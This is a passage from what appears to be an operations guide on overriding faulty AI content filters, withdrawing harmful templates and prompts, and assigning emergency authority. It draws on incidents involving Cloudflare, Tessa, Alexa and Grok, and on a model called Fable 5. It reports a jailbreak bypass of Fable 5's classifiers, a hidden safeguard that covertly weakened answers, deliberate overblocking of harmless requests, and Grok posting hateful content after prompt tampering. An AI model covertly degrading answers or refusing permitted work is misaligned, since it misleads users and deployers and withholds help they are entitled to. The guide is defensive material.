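Whether to override a filter depends on how many people it wrongly blocks, how much harm it stops, and what else would catch that harm. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. A bad update raises the second figure to 20%, so the filter now blocks 199,800 harmless requests a day, while its catch rate stays the same. A second filter stops 70% of the harmful requests that reach it. The daily results of the three main choices are:

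| Choice | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that get through | The same, if the second filter catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty version on | 199,800 | 30 | 100 |
| Switch the filter off | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Revert to the previous version | 4,995 | 30 | 100 |

The table leaves out the second filter's own false positives.

Switching the filter off exposes the service to another 900 harmful requests. The second filter stops 630 of them, and 270 get through. Switching off also avoids 199,800 wrongful blocks, or 740 for each harmful request that gets through, so it is better than leaving the filter on only if one such request does less harm than 740 wrongful blocks. If the second filter misses all 900, the threshold falls to 222.

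For the furniture shop, a "harmful" request may be an attempt to make the assistant swear. Few shops would turn away 740 customers to prevent that, so the shop should switch the filter off. If the filter stops people from getting help with a biological weapon, the operator should leave it on and apologise to users it wrongly blocks. A wrongful block does little harm if the user gets a slightly weaker model's answer instead, but it can do a lot if someone in distress gets an error message.

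Reverting to the previous version is usually better than leaving the faulty filter on or switching it off. If the previous version catches as much harm as the faulty one, reverting frees 194,805 harmless requests without letting through any more harmful ones. Compared with switching off, it stops 270 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4,995 more harmless ones. Switching off would be better only if letting through one harmful request were less bad than about 18 wrongful blocks, or fewer than six if the second filter caught nothing.

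The previous version may be worse at catching harm, since that is often why engineers replaced it. Suppose it catches only 80% of harmful requests, so that 60 get through each day instead of 30. Leaving the faulty version on would stop the extra 30, but it would wrongly block about 6,500 requests for each one it stopped. An operator guarding against mass casualties might accept that tradeoff, but most others should still revert.

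These figures hold only if switching the filter off doesn't change how many people try to misuse the service. If word spreads that the filter is off and harmful requests triple, 900 will get through each day instead of 30, and the break-even figure will fall from 740 to about 230. An operator that has to switch a filter off should keep it off only briefly and avoid publicizing it.

The example also shows that a jump in the share of requests blocked is much better evidence of a faulty filter than a sample of wrongful blocks. The filter normally blocks about 0.6% of all requests, and after the bad update it blocks 20%. Wrongful blocks are weak evidence because harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that even the good version is wrong about 85% of the time when it blocks something.

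### What counts as a second layer

The second filter is useful only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Another of NIST's controls, AC-4(27), calls for redundant filters that use different code and run as separate processes. Two filters that receive the same bad update or use the same word list may make the same mistakes.

A second layer may also act too late to stop anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system asks Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case.

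On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison doesn't measure how much harm both systems missed. The check also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. At a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores.

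Zhang and colleagues explain that the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. It can also limit further harm by helping staff find and close an attacker's account. But it runs after the user has received the answer, so an operator deciding whether to switch off a blocking filter shouldn't count it towards the 70% in the worked example.

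### Fable 5's safety margin

Some filters overblock by design. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
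| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

A "dual use" request could help either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic has set the classifiers to let through only requests that look clearly safe, so they block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones. The company calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

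The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. It also limits what an attacker gains from a trick that fools the classifiers slightly, since the trick may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the technique found by Amazon's researchers is one of these tricks. The company had an interest in playing the technique down, but it offered some evidence. Every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability.

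According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards in general, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a large margin easier to accept because a blocked user still gets a good answer. Even so, Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Only Anthropic can change the margin. A deployer whose customers are repeatedly blocked by it can choose another model or apply for one of the programmes for vetted users.

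### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave no sign when it was active. It targeted requests for help with developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could do this by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

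Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, calling the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Customers' software would also receive a reason for each refusal.

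Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic's practical argument for secrecy. People can repeatedly test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and cause very few false positives. When it announced the change, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives.

The argument is reasonable for attackers, but it overlooks how operators find out that a filter is wrong. A programmer who gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably blame the model or the prompt, and has no block to report. Few false positives would then be reported even if there were many. A deployer couldn't work around the fault either, because it would look like ordinary bad output. A visible filter seems better than a hidden one even if it makes more mistakes, at least if someone is reading the complaints.

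### Retraining instead of reverting

Anthropic soon had to make the cybersecurity classifiers stricter to end the government's suspension of Fable 5. It trained a new classifier on the technique that Amazon had reported. This classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't work out how many wrongful blocks it accepted for each bypass it prevented.

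In the worked example, reverting was usually the best choice. In this case, it would have spared programmers some trouble but reopened the bypass and risked another suspension. Anthropic's only remaining option was slower, which was to make the classifier more accurate.

Anthropic did this first in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it often couldn't distinguish such a person from a scientist. Researchers grow dangerous viruses to make live vaccines, for example, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. The alternative to a very broad filter was to delay the release by weeks or months.

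Staff then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked a range of experts to comment. They produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but it still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model.

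The 85% figure measures how much less the filter intervenes. It would look just as good if the new classifier had started to miss dangerous questions, and "generally" is a vague description of how many it still catches. Any operator who loosens a filter should publish, or at least record, both the drop in interventions and how many dangerous questions the filter still catches.

The cybersecurity figures also need to be read with caution. With Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, programmers using Claude Code get about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the drop comes from a policy change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still blocks requests to exploit them. That part of the drop isn't evidence that the new filter is more accurate, since the old filter was right to block those requests under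 the old policy.

### Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025

Anthropic released its biology update two months after Fable 5, and much of the work before the update went into checking it. An override takes minutes, partly because administrators skip such checks. Skipping them can cause harm, as Cloudflare learned less than three weeks after the November outage in its bot filter.

The incident began while Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's firewall, which filters out malicious requests, could examine only the first 128 kilobytes of each request's content, and the engineers were gradually rolling out an increase to one megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed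 the tool that day and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off.

Cloudflare's engineers used what the company calls a killswitch, although it disables a single rule and is therefore a filter override. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch several times in earlier incidents, but never on a rule whose action was to run a second set of rules. The software correctly skipped the second set, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it try to process that set's results anyway. There were no results, so the software failed and visitors saw blank pages.

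The setting reached Cloudflare's whole network in about a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50 UTC, three minutes after the errors began. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The outage affected sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

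The engineers had taken more care changing a working filter than removing an idle tool. Most people would have done the same because turning something off feels safe, even though other software may depend on it. Switching off the furniture shop's output filter to stop false positives will cause a new problem if the filter also removes card numbers or adds a label that the chat window needs to display an answer.

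Overrides are still worth having. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about system reliability, argues strongly for killswitches because systems will always behave unexpectedly, and operators can respond better if they can change more settings while the system runs. Cloudflare's switch had helped in several earlier incidents, and reversing it ended the December 5 outage.

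### Testing an override before and during use

Cloudflare's procedure worked for the kinds of rule engineers had tried it on. Operators should therefore use a copy of the system to test each override on every kind of filter it might have to disable, and repeat the test after major changes.

In a real emergency, the administrator can first apply the override to a small share of traffic. In the worked example, 1% of traffic for five minutes is about 35 requests, which is enough to see whether the override crashes the software or stops the wrongful blocking. If it crashes the software, most of the requests will fail. If the administrator is reverting a filter that blocks 20% of harmless requests, the faulty filter should block about seven of the 35 and the restored version probably none.

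Such a trial reveals almost nothing about harmful requests, because the 1% would include only about ten of them a day. To check whether the restored version still catches them, the operator needs a stored set of harmful examples that it can run through the filter in a few minutes. The set should include the cases that led engineers to replace that version.

In 2026, Cloudflare finished a programme of safer configuration changes and better emergency access for staff, which it says would have prevented both outages. Cloudflare had explained in December that security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed during both outages. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used the company's own test for telling people from bots, and that test was down. An AI product's administrators will have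 the same problem if they can reach the filter's settings only through the gateway or login system that the filter has broken.

Turning the repaired filter back on can also go wrong, so the administrator can first run it in log-only mode while the restored version keeps blocking requests, and compare the two. If the repaired filter would have blocked about 0.6% of requests and still catches the stored harmful examples, it can take over. If it would have blocked 20%, the engineers haven't found the fault yet, but the test hasn't cost any customer an answer.

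## Withdrawing harmful responses, prompts and templates

Sometimes the harmful text is already in a file, such as a stored reply about refunds. Administrators can then withdraw that file without changing the model or the filters. A filter, by contrast, has to check every message because nobody knows in advance what the model will write.

Template quarantine withdraws a template from use and keeps a sealed copy of the text for investigators. The name is descriptive, not an established standard. Software companies tend to use "quarantine" for larger things. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, administrators can quarantine a whole agent while they investigate a security or compliance problem. Its users and makers can still see the agent but can't use it. Similarly, staff should be able to read a quarantined template, but the product shouldn't be able to send it.

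### What administrators can withdraw

Five kinds of stored text can lead to a harmful message:

| Item | How it reaches the user | How to take it out of use | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The product sends it word for word | Disable the entry | Translations, and copies in other channels |
| Fill-in template | The product adds details, such as an order number, and sends it | Disable the template, or correct the data that fills it | The same, plus other templates that use the bad data |
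| System prompt | The model follows it in every answer | Restore an earlier version, or remove the faulty lines | Bad answers in conversations already under way |
| Retrieved document | The model draws on it for some answers | Block the document and remove it from the search index | Older editions, and other documents that quote it |
| Cached answer | The product repeats it without calling the model | Delete the entry | The template or document it came from |

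A fill-in template can go wrong in its text, its variables or its conditions. ServiceNow's *Create or modify a response template* describes variables, which the software fills from a database, and conditions, which a case must meet before staff can use the template. If someone returning an electric lamp receives a reply meant for wooden chairs, the condition needs fixing rather than the text.

Some vendors use "template" for other things, such as the filter settings in Google's Model Armor or the ready-made chatbots in Infobip's *Create a Chatbot from a Template*. An administrator who is told to "pull the refund template" and removes the wrong kind could disable a set of filters while the bad reply keeps going out. According to Google Cloud's instructions, a Model Armor template can also include a custom error message for blocked prompts or answers, so staff looking for a harmful sentence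 should check there too.

### A refund template in three languages

Suppose the furniture shop's support bot gives refunds for faulty lamps without asking customers to post them back. The customer unplugs the lamp, cuts the cable so that nobody can use it, and sends a photo. An editor who was shortening the French template has removed the instruction to unplug the lamp first, so a customer who follows the new version may cut a live cable. The shop also has German and Dutch copies. It could proceed like this:

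1. Find the item behind the bad message.
2. Block its use and put a neutral reply in its place.
3. Seal a copy with its version history.
4. Clear the caches.
5. Search for copies and variants.
6. Test every language and channel.
7. Warn the customers who received the message.
8. Release a corrected version, or delete the template.

The first step is quick if the product records the template's name and version with every message it sends. Otherwise staff have to search for the sentence shown in a customer's screenshot, which won't work if the model reworded it. The shop also depends on somebody complaining. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI health advice causes harm, users have no channel to report it and no record exists outside the platform. A "report this answer" button that attaches the message's record would make harmful messages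 easier to report and trace.

Blocking a template is safer than deleting it. Infobip warns customers who delete a dialog, a stored piece of conversation, to change or remove everything that refers to it, including menu items in other dialogs. Someone in a hurry will probably miss a reference. Deletion can also be permanent and slow to take full effect. When an administrator deletes certain agents in Microsoft 365, this also deletes all associated files, and the agent may stay on some users' lists for up to 24 hours, although they can't interact with it.

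The neutral reply should replace the old template so that menu options linked to it still work. It might ask customers not to cut anything and to call the shop. If the shop only removes the template, the product may let the model write its own refund instructions, and the model could copy the dangerous step from earlier chats. The shop should ideally write this reply in all three languages before any emergency.

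The sealed copy should include the text, its variables and conditions, and a record of who changed what and when. The shop can use the date of the edit to work out which customers to warn, and keeping the record also meets any legal duty to preserve evidence.

Searching for variants takes the most care. At Infobip, each chatbot template is for one channel and one language, so a French reply in the web chat and the same reply on WhatsApp would be separate items. A search for the French sentence also won't find the Dutch one. Staff have to look for everything on the same subject and check which version each translator worked from. Here the German copy came from the English original and still has the warning, but the Dutch copy came from the shortened French one and lacks it. The shop should block all three translations until people who read those languages have checked them, because a late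 refund does far less harm than an electric shock.

Withdrawing the template doesn't undo what customers have already read, so the warning matters as much as the block. Afterwards, a second person should approve the corrected text, and the shop can delete the sealed copy once it is no longer needed as evidence.

### Clearing the caches

A cache stores each answer under a label, usually the question that produced it. Some caches also match questions with similar meanings, so "lamp refund" and "money back for my lamp" may return the same stored answer.

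Staff should block the template before they clear anything, because if it is still live, the next customer's question will put the bad answer straight back. The servers may also have saved copies of the template, as they do with feature flags, and those copies need refreshing before anything is cleared.

The shop can delete only the affected answers if the cache records which templates and documents went into each one. If it doesn't, the shop has to empty the whole cache. Emptying it is safe, but every question goes to the model until the cache refills, so answers slow down and the bill rises. Staff should save the bad entries to the sealed copy before deleting them, as they may be the only record of what customers saw.

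Staff can easily overlook the copies that browsers and phone apps may keep, and the bad reply that remains in the customer's conversation. The shop can't reach the browser and app copies, which expire only when a timer runs out. The model may read the reply in the conversation and repeat the advice, but staff can mark that reply so the product leaves it out of the model's input.

### WhatsApp's automatic pauses

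Meta's WhatsApp automatically withdraws low-rated templates that businesses send to customers. The first time a template falls to the lowest quality rating, WhatsApp pauses it for three hours. The second time, WhatsApp pauses it for six hours, and the third time, WhatsApp disables it, according to Meta's *Template pausing*. Businesses can't send a paused template, and Meta advises them to halt any automated campaign that relies on one.

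Meta also blocks some copies of paused templates. WhatsApp has a feature called Direct Send for routine notices and login codes. If a business uses it to send a message that matches a paused template, the message fails and the business gets an error code (Meta's *Integrity and content guidelines*). This prevents businesses from getting around a pause by sending the same words through Direct Send. Meta may also send out a new or recently unpaused template gradually, so that poor feedback can stop it before it reaches many people (Meta's *Template pacing*).

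The system is a good model for speed and staged release, but its trigger is wrong for dangerous advice. Ratings depend on how customers react, and customers might like being offered a refund without having to post a lamp back, even if the advice is dangerous. The pause also has a fixed length, so it can end before anyone has corrected the text. A business that learns of a dangerous template has to withdraw it itself and keep it withdrawn.

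### Tessa

The chatbot Tessa had one bad prewritten reply and also generated bad answers, and its operators needed very different measures to deal with each. Researchers built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version they tested could send only prewritten replies. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, says in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails."

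In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones, which can encourage the thinking behind an eating disorder. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the line was soon removed. Who wrote it is still disputed. Michiel Rauws, founder of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said it came from the chatbot's pre-scripted text. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

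In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder and worked in the field, asked Tessa for help. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. There was no single line to remove this time, because Cass had added a question-and-answer feature the year before that used generative AI to write new replies. Less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken the whole chatbot down.

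NEDA and Cass disagreed about this change too. Rauws told Michigan Public that it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said the arrangement had "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws also said that Cass had corrected an earlier bad answer from the new feature after hearing from NEDA, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant.

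A shared record of every reply and setting, with names and dates, would have settled most of this. It might also have shown NEDA that Tessa was no longer the chatbot the researchers had tested. The obvious fix was to switch off the new feature and return to the written replies, but neither side has explained why that didn't happen. NEDA was also closing its human helpline at the time, so it had lost the most natural fallback.

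### Alexa's written answers

Stored text can also be used to remedy harmful responses. Amazon's staff write fixed answers, which Amazon calls manual overrides, for its voice assistant, Alexa, to give to certain questions instead of generated ones. These are almost the opposite of filter overrides because they add a restriction.

On September 3, 2024, a video spread on X in which a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa declined to promote a candidate, but when she asked the same about Kamala Harris, it praised Harris's "proven track record of accomplishments". Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites an unnamed source who knew what Amazon had told congressional staff, and who said Amazon had written overrides for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, because few people asked about her. From July 21, when she entered the race,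 to September 2, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times.

The override for Trump worked as intended, but it covered only one side. If neither candidate had had an override, Alexa would presumably have offered reasons to vote for each, which would have broken Amazon's rules but looked much less biased. Staff who write such answers should therefore start from the full list of candidates, medicines or products and cover every item, including those people rarely ask about.

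Amazon learned of the video within an hour and had an override for Harris in place within two. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), based on internal documents, reports that finding the cause took longer. Amazon was right to block the responses before diagnosing the problem. The cause was Info LLM, a component Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. It had at first reduced errors on political questions.

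The block still left gaps. Employees found a post, viewed nearly 3 million times, showing Alexa listing several reasons when someone asked why they should *not* vote for Trump. Staff blocked that answer as well. Amazon later reviewed its system and, according to Fox Business' source, now has overrides for all candidates and a number of other election questions. These overrides cover only questions that someone has anticipated, and users will always ask others.

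### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is stored text, so operators can withdraw it exactly, but its effects are harder to trace because it acts through the model. In 2025, xAI twice had to withdraw instructions for Grok's account on X.

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the Grok account's prompt to require a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompts (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). The company restored the previous prompt, promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing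 Grok's prompts.

Restoring the prompt may not have ended every effect of the change. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may have been a side effect of the same change, though xAI hadn't confirmed it. That February, xAI had removed an instruction that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism over misinformation, but Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. Whatever the cause, operators should check the answers after they withdraw a prompt to confirm that the old behaviour has returned.

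The second failure began at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, when a software update added old, abandoned instructions to Grok's input. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's staff had noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and "immediately began investigating". If they meant morning in California, Grok kept posting for at least three more hours. They should have blocked Grok from posting before they investigated.

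xAI investigated carefully, using ablations, which meant removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad answers stopped. The results pointed to a few lines, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and another that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. In a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more hate speech. Someone reading those lines on a list of stored text would probably have found them harmless. A search for offensive words finds bad templates but can miss bad instructions, which may contain no offensive words, so operators have to test instructions on realistic conversations.

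xAI's published prompt history helped outsiders less than the company had promised. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in this public record, which staff updated by hand. The instructions had come in through other code. An operator therefore needs to save both the prompt file and the complete text that the model receives from all sources. Most users can't check either. In November 2025, only two of eight leading developers, Anthropic and xAI, published their system prompts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published prompts for its own apps but not for the models that deployers rent.

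xAI then removed the old instructions and rebuilt the system around them. Its new prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well supported, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* reports. Within days xAI had to change the prompt again. Grok 4, the newest model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, with what xAI called "undesirable results" (Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025)). By then the web was full of articles about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had withdrawn the instructions, but their output had become a retrieved document. The new prompt told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

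### Google's health summaries

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above some search results, listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that they were healthy. Google had no faulty instructions to remove in this case.

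Google stopped showing AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches returned ordinary website excerpts instead. But shorter versions such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026).

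Those gaps seem to have closed quickly. According to Storyboard18, none of the reworded searches showed an Overview when checked several hours after The Guardian's report. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot for search, so users could reach generated text with one more click. Other health searches still showed Overviews.

Google disputed that all the answers were wrong, as its clinicians found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. The numbers may have been accurate, but the summaries could still mislead patients by not saying whom the numbers applied to. Google could have fixed a stored reply by adding a sentence, but for generated summaries it had to block searches one at a time or improve the whole system.

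### When there is no stored original

A court case involving Google showed the same limit. In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the websites that the Overviews linked to made that association. The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal warning on February 2 and then resubmitted it through an online form, but a new search on February 10 still produced much the same claims (PPC Land, 2026).

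The Munich court granted an interim injunction in May even though the texts had already disappeared, partly because nothing prevented the system from generating the same statements again (The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. Whatever happens to the legal reasoning, the court was right about the technology, because an answer that has stopped appearing may return when a user asks the right question.

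Suppose the advice to cut a live cable had come from the furniture shop's model rather than a template. The shop would have three quick options. It could add a line to the system prompt forbidding such advice, which the model would usually follow. It could block answers containing "cut the cable", but this would miss "snip the cord" and the same advice in other languages. A classifier would catch more rewordings, but would also catch some harmless questions about wiring. Finally, the shop could, like Amazon, recognise questions about lamp refunds and send a written answer, but this would fail when a customer asked in an unexpected way. Using all three would leave fewer gaps, because a message would have to get past each of them.

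Testing can't show that the gaps have closed. If staff ask 300 varied questions and never get the bad advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of tests. With 1,000 lamp questions a month, that would be ten customers. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. If the bad advice is in a stored template instead, the shop can block the template and check in its log that no more messages are sent from it.

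Blocking individual answers also can't keep up with a system that makes many different mistakes. An analysis by the startup Oumi, cited by The Decoder, found that Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time. Nobody can write an override for every wrong answer. If errors on a subject are common and dangerous, it is better to switch off generated answers for the whole subject, even though this also removes many good ones.

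Stored templates answer only the questions somebody expected, and the software may choose the wrong one. People can also write harmful advice, as Tessa's line about snacks shows. If the product has the model reword a template to sound friendlier, the customer gets generated text that no one has checked.

Pre-written replies make the most sense where questions are predictable and a wrong answer could injure someone or cost them money. A furniture shop could use them for safety instructions, refund terms and what to do if a lamp gives off smoke. It could keep perhaps thirty in three languages, have someone read them all twice a year, and let the model write freely on questions such as whether a grey sofa would go with a green rug.

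## Who may act, on what grounds and how fast

Blocking a bad template takes seconds, but a company can lose hours working out who may do it. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error at their organisation. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. A chief executive may be the right person to answer for the harm afterwards, but staff should be able to switch off a refund tool in the middle of the night without the chief executive's permission.

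O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four stages, adapted from a NIST guide to computer security incidents. During preparation, the company decides who may do what, and on what evidence. During monitoring, it watches for problems and separates real alarms from false ones. During execution, it contains the harm and moves users to a fallback, and during recovery, it repairs the product and decides whether to turn it back on.

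### Preparation

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer put one team in charge of all this, such as a security operations centre, which watches a company's systems day and night. The furniture shop has no such team, but it can write a single page that lists its switches. The figures here are only illustrations:

| Action | Who may take it | Written trigger | When the time limit runs out | Before returning to normal |
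|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the refund tool | Anyone on the duty rota | Two refunds that nobody requested | After 4 hours the owner reviews it; the tool stays off | Test orders pass, and two people agree |
| Block a template | Any customer service employee | Advice that could injure someone | The owner reviews it the next day; the block stays | A second person approves the new text |
| Close the whole chat | The duty manager | Customers can see each other's data, or a narrower control has failed | After 1 hour the owner reviews it; the chat stays closed | Tests from an ordinary account pass, and two people agree |
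| Loosen the abuse filter | Two people on the rota | The filter blocks over 5% of messages for ten minutes | After 2 hours the old setting returns by itself | The repaired filter catches the stored harmful examples |

Each switch also needs a named owner, who keeps it working and reviews every use. The owner doesn't have to be the person who uses it. Each owner needs a deputy to cover absences. O'Brien and colleagues also want the plan to specify who takes over if the top decision-makers can't be reached.

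The people on duty need permission to act without asking an executive. Toyota gave its factory workers this authority with the Andon cord, which any of them could pull to stop the production line. O'Brien and colleagues note that Amazon similarly lets customer service agents remove a product from sale when buyers report defects.

Written triggers make it easier to use that permission, because an employee who followed one can't be accused of panicking. But they cover only the faults that somebody foresaw, so O'Brien and colleagues would also train staff for unfamiliar problems and give them general severity levels, temporary limits to apply while investigating, and a list of people to call.

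An emergency account is a spare administrator login for when the normal one fails. Cloudflare's outages showed that it shouldn't depend on the gateway or login system it may have to repair. It is also an obvious target for theft. If the account can only restrict the product, a thief could close the shop's chat but couldn't remove the filter that protects payment details. Each use should alert several people at once.

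The system should log who used a switch, when, why, and what the setting was before. Administrators whose actions are logged shouldn't be able to edit the log.

Time limits have to work differently for overrides and restrictions. When an override that loosened a filter expires, the old setting can return automatically, and the worst result is more wrongful blocks. If a disabled refund tool came back automatically, overpayments could resume while everyone was asleep. When a restriction reaches its time limit, the system should therefore only alert the person responsible and leave the restriction in place.

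Staff should also write the notice to users in advance. It can tell them what is unavailable, what they can do instead and when to expect an update. A notice about a loosened filter can wait until the filter is back to normal.

### One person to restrict, two to loosen

Under the rules in the table, one person may restrict the product, but loosening a filter takes two people, because a needless restriction is easier to notice and reverse. If someone needlessly turns off the refund tool, customers complain within the hour and a colleague turns it back on. A needlessly loosened self-harm filter may go unnoticed, and restoring it doesn't protect a user who has already read an answer it would have blocked.

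Medical trials already work this way. O'Brien and colleagues describe how the company or an independent safety board could pause a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill. Restarting required an investigation, a recommendation from the board and a review by regulators. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logging among the access controls on the weights of its unreleased models. These controls are meant to stop one insider, or someone with one insider's password, from taking the weights, and a second approver protects a filter in the same way.

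Finding a second approver takes time, and a faulty filter does harm while everyone waits. In the filter example, the bad update blocked about 139 harmless requests a minute, so a ten-minute wait would wrongly block roughly 1,400. To reduce this harm, the company can put two people on call and expect an answer within five minutes. It can also let one person restore the filter's previous version, since two people approved that version when it was new. This exception shouldn't apply if engineers replaced the old version because attackers had found a way past it.

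The company might let one person loosen a swearing filter for fifteen minutes if nobody else answers, but it should wait for someone else to answer before loosening a filter that guards against biological weapons.

It isn't always clear which changes count as restrictions. Returning to an earlier system prompt may tighten some answers and loosen others. If it does both, it should need two people. Switching off a crisis line's chatbot is formally a restriction, but it could hurt someone who is using it. One person should be able to switch it off alone only if a human takes over the conversations.

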